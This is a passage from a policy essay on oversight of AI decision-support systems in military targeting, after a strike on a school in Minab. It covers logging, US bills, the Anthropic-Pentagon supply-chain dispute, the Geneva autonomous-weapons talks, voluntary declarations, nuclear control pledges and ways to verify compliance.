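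Logs take the least effort of these measures, because software can write most of them automatically. The Pentagon does not seem to have had adequate logs in 2024, since it could not determine whether it had used AI in that year's strikes in Iraq. Two years later, in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind attacks on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Record-keeping may have improved by then, but the declaration describes a whole campaign, and a family in Minab could not learn from it what software had shown the people who approved a particular strike.

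A useful log would store the software version, the suggestion and its rank, the age of the records behind it, any warnings, the names of those who approved or rejected it, and how long they looked at it. An inspector could then see which approvals took only 20 seconds. The Pentagon already requires similar records when its teams use AI to write software, and it would be odd to demand less when AI suggests buildings to bomb. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, software teams must record the models, versions and main datasets, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

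### After civilians die

A military that has hit a school because of an old record may soon do it again, since other records in the same database are just as old. Brian Hudson's commentary at Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new versions once a service has failed too often. He adds that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or lawfulness.

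Commanders would object that an enemy could stage or exaggerate deaths to trigger a pause, and that losing Maven during a war could get their own soldiers killed. A more serious weakness is that staff who went back to working by hand would still be using the same database. After Minab, it would have made more sense to pause attacks on every site that nobody had re-examined for several years, whether or not software had suggested it. That would also have let most of the campaign continue.

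Reviewers need to be independent because the people who approved a strike have reason to protect themselves. They also need to publish their findings, as Minab shows. In July Just Security cited reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, but Bloomberg's sources later said that reviewers before the strike had trusted the record throughout. Commanders who ignored a warning deserve far more blame than commanders who never received one, and the public can't tell which account is right without the Pentagon's findings.

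Compensation has usually been small. In 2015 a US gunship fired for over an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US government apologised and offered the families $6,000 for each death, according to the news organisation ProPublica. In the earlier example of 600 strikes, paying $6,000 for each death would have made careful checking only $24,000 cheaper than careless checking.

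### The US civilian-harm programme

For a few years the United States had staff to do much of this work. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promised to learn from the mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021. That strike and a New York Times series on earlier strikes led to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of 2022. The Pentagon assigned about 200 people to the programme. About 30 worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and others joined the staffs of regional and special operations commands.

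Before an operation, these teams were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to update the no-strike list. After reports of harm, they were supposed to assess what had gone wrong and add the lessons to training. One former adviser mentioned a budget of $7 million, about the price of a few Tomahawk missiles.

Former staff told ProPublica in March 2026 that about 90 percent of the programme was gone. The cuts began in early 2025 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who made "lethality" his priority. Most commands kept one adviser or none. CENTCOM cut its advisers from ten to one, then refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. The Pentagon cannot legally close the centre without Congress's consent, but Wes Bryant, who used to work there, says it has no mission, mandate or budget. In 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the military could not comply with its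 own policy on civilian harm.

Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The failure of those procedures to catch the error at Minab weakens this argument. Former officials say the programme would almost certainly have saved lives over the past year, but they helped run it, and it did not last long enough for anyone to measure its effect. A report by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also found faults in the programme, including that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders had trouble monitoring some of the new policies.

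The programme's teams could have brought in information from outside the target database, which the reviewers at Minab lacked. But the teams depended on the support of whoever ran the Pentagon, and the people they were meant to protect could not vote in the United States. The posts would have been harder to cut if the law had required a minimum number at each command.

### Bills in Congress

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026.

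| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Testing and certification, with systems sorted by how much human judgement they need |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | A named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans on AI in nuclear launches, on tracking people in the US, and on lethal force without human judgement |
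| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Audit records, and human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Designs that operators can understand and control, and records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly, Tom Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills of military staff |

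The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of these proposals into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to Liang, systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also record failures and near misses in a central register. Slotkin's bill would have let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, but the committee's version has no waiver.

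The House version is vaguer but goes further on decision support. It would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which would include Maven. It would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Just Security points out that the Senate proposals concentrate on the final decision to use force, although software may already have shaped the target list by then. It also notes that none of them limits the pace of attacks or requires an inquiry into AI's role after a strike has killed civilians. A force could therefore comply with most of them and still approve 1,000 targets a day from old records. The best approach would probably combine the House's scope with the Senate's detail and add a duty to investigate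 and publish the findings.

None of this is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and the House passed its bill on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and current funding runs out on 11 December. In early December, Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* described arguments about money, Iran and military cooperation with Israel, so AI does not seem to be the obstacle.

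If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress with Democratic majorities starts over. The AI provisions might do well in that case, because the Senate text mostly follows a bill by Reed, who is in line to lead the Armed Services Committee. The president would still have to sign any new bill.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can set limits without waiting for Congress. Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court filing that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's summary in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply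 chain label*.

The two sides did not agree. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump and Hegseth announced that the government would remove Anthropic from its supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

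Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that openly enforcing a contract was neither. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it.

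The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", read alongside "sabotage", requires deception or subversion. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose terms it disliked.

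Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely.

A company can defend setting limits on the grounds that it knows its own product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and developers are well placed to judge that. "All lawful uses" also gives a supplier little assurance when there is almost no law on AI in targeting and the president can have the main policy rewritten. Companies are also normally free to decide not to sell something.

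One objection to supplier limits is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a different company might use the same power to block operations that most people support. Amodei partly accepts this. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports him saying that the military should make operational decisions and that his two exceptions concern only broad areas of use. Another objection is that armed forces need to know that software will work during an operation. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt that Claude would.

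Whichever side is right in principle, Anthropic's limits protected few civilians abroad. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other suppliers, so one company's refusal did not stop it from doing anything. Neither limit applied to decision support. Claude was part of Maven when US forces struck the school in Minab, and Anthropic's terms allowed this use because people approved the targets. A supplier could probably do more good by publishing how often its model invents facts in intelligence summaries and by requiring buyers to keep logs. But the appeals court's reading of the law makes even modest conditions risky. National Law Review notes that this reading could apply to a software company that merely has the ability to cut off a customer who does not pay.

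### Britain's policy advisers

Britain, unlike the United States, has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Under British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser asks whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether they should.

The essay's example is a strike on an enemy commander in a crowded area near a major cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but the commander is in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. A targeting system would rank him highly because of his seniority, and a lawyer would have no reason to object. The policy adviser is the person most likely to ask about the talks.

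In the United States, commanders and political leaders also weigh such questions, and the civilian-harm teams gave them some help. But after the cuts to those teams and Hegseth's dismissal of the military's top lawyers in early 2025, fewer people have the job of raising doubts. The British arrangement also has limits. A policy adviser who saw the entry for the Minab school would have read "barracks" like everyone else, and one adviser can't think about 1,000 targets a day. Doctrine describes what should happen, but nobody has published figures on how often British policy advisers stop a strike.

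War on the Rocks suggests using AI to search for legal, ethical and political reasons not to carry out an attack that AI has recommended. That could help an overworked adviser, particularly if the system searching for objections used different data from the one that recommended the attack.

### Rules for diplomats and mediators

Foreign ministries and mediators could adapt most of these rules. Disclosure should depend on the user's role. A mediator should tell the parties which tool the team is using, who supplies it and what information it receives, because they are trusting the mediator to be neutral. A delegation negotiating for its own side need not tell its opponent any of this, just as it need not reveal which lawyers it has consulted. But its minister and any legislators who later examine the deal should know when a proposed concession came from a model.

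Source checks matter most for summaries and forecasts. Every statement in an AI summary of a draft agreement should cite a numbered clause so that a diplomat can look it up. This catches invented terms but not omitted terms, which caused the damage in the earlier border crossing example. Someone therefore has to read the full text, starting with the clauses on territory, troops and prisoners if time is short. A ministry that acts on a forecast of violence could ask its embassy or local organisations whether they see the same signs.

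The Pentagon's rules for programmers are a reasonable model for data protection. They forbid staff to enter non-public information into a generative AI tool unless the tool runs on the department's own systems and has official approval. For some projects, the supplier must also guarantee that it will not train public models on the department's data, and must let officials audit how people use the tool. A foreign ministry could copy both rules almost word for word.

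Mediators would find it harder to keep logs. An armed force should record as much as possible, but a complete record of a mediator's sessions would reveal which commanders are privately willing to stop fighting. Mediators could record which version of the tool they used, which drafts they showed the parties and who approved them, and delete what they were told in confidence. Investigators could then see who had proposed a bad clause, though not always why.

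A named person should read and approve every text, in each language, before it goes to the other side. Software can now translate a ceasefire into three languages in seconds, but a small difference between versions can matter for decades. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories" it had occupied, according to the English version of the resolution. The French version can be read as "from the territories", meaning all of them, and governments have argued about the difference ever since.

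## International rules and commitments

The laws of war bind every country that uses AI to choose targets, but no treaty has rules specifically for AI decision support. States have worked on new rules in UN talks in Geneva, in the General Assembly and through voluntary declarations. The Geneva talks, which are the most likely to produce binding law, do not cover decision support.

| Text | Status | Does it cover decision support? |
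|---|---|---|
| Elements of rules on autonomous weapons, Geneva, 2026 | Not binding; talks continue until 2028 | No |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | Recommendations | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
| Texts from summits on responsible military AI | Voluntary | Yes |
| Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons | Political promises | Some versions partly cover it |
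| Manchester Compact | Britain's proposal for 2027 | Not settled |

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last restricted a new type of weapon in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers.

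A group of government experts began drafting elements of possible rules on autonomous weapons in 2024. The group held 30 days of formal meetings and agreed on a text in early September 2026, according to its chair in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text affirms the need for human control and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law.

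The United States and Russia got much of the detail removed from the text. They spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The final version no longer says that weapons must be predictable and reliable, or that people must be able to explain and trace what the weapons do. Without a traceability rule, a state could field a weapon that leaves no record of why it attacked a bus. The text also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas it previously covered all international law, including the human rights law that limits police use of force.

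The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. A News reports that members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and that the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not agree to a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

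### Why decision support falls outside the talks

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Software that puts a school on a target list and waits for a colonel's approval doesn't fit that description, however quickly the colonel gives it. A state could therefore keep a weapon outside the rules by having someone press a button before each attack.

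A clause that the US and Russia deleted would have come closest to dealing with this problem. It would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack, according to the Washington Post. If that meant reviewing every target, a weapon that complied would no longer have been autonomous under the December description. This may be one reason states developing autonomous weapons opposed the clause.

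The December draft also called for training in a system's limits, measures against automation bias, and investigations after possible violations. All of these would be useful for decision support, but they applied only to autonomous weapons.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. This would rule out an autonomous attack on the substation from the first section, which becomes a military objective only through the enemy's use of it, and that use can change before the weapon arrives. A commander could still approve the attack on the advice of software, even if the software shows the hospital on the wrong power line.

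Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways to deal with this gap. States could add decision support to their existing work on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. Adding it in Geneva would mean reopening a description that took years to agree on, and Russia or the United States could block the change. Separate talks would start with no agreed text but could focus on how people use recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three could be justified and that the choice depends on what governments will accept. They recommend that states consider whether separate talks are needed.

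### A treaty or existing law

Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 supported binding rules in November. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. That vote committed them to very little, so the lower figures are a better guide to how many would press for a treaty.

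Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the November talks while the United States looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States didn't want binding rules either, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one.

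Russia's argument has some force because much of the current text restates existing law. A new ban on using weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law would forbid little that is lawful now. The ICRC itself wants the text to go beyond existing law, mainly by banning autonomous weapons that target people. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban and another on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control; existing law contains neither ban.

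Another reason Austria gave for a treaty is that, without agreed rules, each country will interpret existing ones in its own way. For example, two armies could both accept that they must take "feasible" precautions, while one lets an autonomous weapon search a city for a week and the other allows its weapon only an hour over open sea. An agreed limit on time or area would let outsiders see whether either army had broken it.

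States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that governments can agree on a weapons treaty in 15 months. No single country could block such a treaty, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Many armies destroyed their stocks because of the landmine treaty, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But members can leave when they feel threatened, and five European countries, including Finland and Poland, have recently done so because of Russia.

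### The General Assembly

The General Assembly has given decision support more attention. In December 2024, in resolution 79/239, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/58, a year later, led to informal exchanges among governments and other groups in Geneva in June 2026. Such exchanges can set an agenda but cannot create binding obligations.

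Campaigners made the most detailed demands for limits. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the exchanges, calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as "the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would end once rules ensured, among other things, reliable data, output that people can explain and trace, and a pace that users can mentally handle.

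The word "basis" would leave the scope of a moratorium unclear. The moratorium would clearly cover a system like Lavender, whose scores mark people as suspected fighters, but less clearly a map that displays a target analysts found years ago. States would have to define the forbidden role, such as first suggesting a target or supplying the only evidence for it. A complete ban would also stop software that looks for reasons not to attack, unless the text made an exception.

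Human Rights Watch makes a stronger argument, that an armed force should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander under pressure can do less than one with a week to prepare. But while a crew facing a missile about to launch cannot choose its deadline, a headquarters that decides to attack 1,000 sites on the first morning has chosen how little time its reviewers get. Protecting the attacker's own troops is a legitimate military reason for a large surprise attack, but it would justify speed only for the targets that threaten those troops.

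### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The State Department says it covers decision support. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and for states to test systems throughout their life, train staff to recognise automation bias, and keep documentation that defence personnel can audit.

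The declaration does not ask states to record which strikes used AI, so a government can endorse it and still be unable to say what its software did. In 2024, the US military could not say whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed a student in Iraq. No outside body checks compliance, and states face no penalty for ignoring the declaration.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* at the Seoul summit in September 2024. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final text. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

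Human Rights Watch objects that the declarations' use of "responsibility" is vague and can obscure duties that states already have. A promise to use AI responsibly sounds more optional than the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Still, voluntary declarations can cover decision support without every state's consent, and legislators can quote them as a standard when questioning ministers. So far, there is little evidence that they have changed how states fight military campaigns.

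### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their pledges are worded differently, and the wording determines how far each one covers AI advice.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision, while the 2022 wording also covers the actions that inform it. An early version of the US-led Political Declaration contained the 2022 wording. The final version left it out, but the Seoul summit's text includes it.

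Suppose software reports that radar tracks are probably incoming missiles, a language model recommends a nuclear threat, and a president with ten minutes to decide follows the advice. A human made the decision, so nobody has broken the Biden–Xi promise. The 2022 promise would require people to take part in producing the warning, but it doesn't limit how much of the warning may come from AI or require that the president know about AI's role. These gaps matter because models in the benchmark described earlier often gave different advice when researchers repeated a question.

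A better pledge could require states to keep at least one source of warning that doesn't use AI, and to label any assessment or option that AI helped write. A state could do both without revealing its war plans, but other governments would still have to trust that it was complying.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

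The proposal is about AI in general, and one of Burnham's main worries was AI that improves itself without human direction. The proposal's effect on targeting will depend on whether it covers armed forces, which agreements on AI often exempt. If it does, the part on disclosing incidents could matter most, because a government that had accepted this duty would have to explain what software contributed to a strike like the one on the school in Minab. The Pentagon has still not done so for that strike.

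The G20 includes the United States, Russia and China, so an agreement there would reach the main military powers. But it works by consensus, and its statements are not legally binding. Britain's position is also mixed. The Guardian reported that Britain had opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons nine days before Burnham's announcement. In 2025 Britain tested Project ASGARD, a prototype system meant to shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

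### Checking compliance

Limits on targeting software are hard to verify because inspectors can't count software as they count missile launchers in satellite images. A state can copy the software, update it overnight or change a setting after the inspectors leave, and the same program may also plan fuel deliveries. Limits on decision support are even harder to check than limits on autonomous weapons, because inspectors would have to verify how people behaved. They would need to know what the human reviewers saw, how long they looked and whether they were free to refuse. That information is in target files, which no army wants to show a rival because they reveal intelligence sources.

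One proposed substitute is to seal the records at the time of the attack and open them only if questions arise. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested this for autonomous weapons in their 2013 paper *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Adapted to decision support, it would work like this:

1. For each strike, software writes a file like the log described in the previous section.
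2. The state calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It gives the code to an international body and keeps the file secret.
4. If investigators later open the file, they recalculate the code. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since.

Random checks would need few files. Suppose reviewers spent less than 30 seconds on 5 percent of a large campaign's strikes. If inspectors opened 60 files at random, the chance of finding at least one of those strikes would be:

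**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent**

A hash cannot show that the record was honest to begin with. For example, an officer could leave a target on the screen for half an hour while doing something else. A state could also fail to register some strikes, although outside monitors could compare the number of hashes with the number of attacks they had counted. The hardest part would be finding inspectors whom the state trusts with its files and the victims trust to report honestly.

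Other proposals rely on openness. The December draft in Geneva encouraged states to share their weapons review practices, but allowed them to withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Human Rights Watch wants governments to disclose AI's role in their use of force and develop common practices for auditing and for reviews after attacks. States could also limit the number of targets attacked in a day. Satellites and local monitors can roughly count strikes, so this limit would be easier to check than a rule on how carefully staff reviewed the targets.

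Rules can be worth having even when compliance is hard to verify. Neither the ban on blinding lasers nor the proportionality rule has inspectors. But few armies had much to gain from blinding lasers, while many believe that faster targeting wins battles. If each side suspects that the other approves targets in seconds, both will be tempted to do the same, so a limit on AI decision support needs verification more than the laser ban did.

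### Guidance for mediators

None of these texts sets rules for AI in peace mediation, and the nearest guidance comes from outside arms control. The International Bar Association's 2025 guidelines on AI in mediation help with disclosure and confidentiality, but they suit commercial disputes better than talks with armed groups. In 2019 the UN's political department and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, published a toolkit on digital technology for mediators in armed conflicts. It covers data security and social media but predates chatbots that can draft ceasefire agreements.

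Guidance for peace mediators would not need a treaty or the consent of every state. The UN could require its envoys to follow disclosure and data-protection rules like those in the previous section, and mediators who work for governments or private organisations could adopt the same rules. The parties to a negotiation could also write the rules into its terms before it begins. Unlike the victims of an air strike, they could walk out if someone broke the rules.
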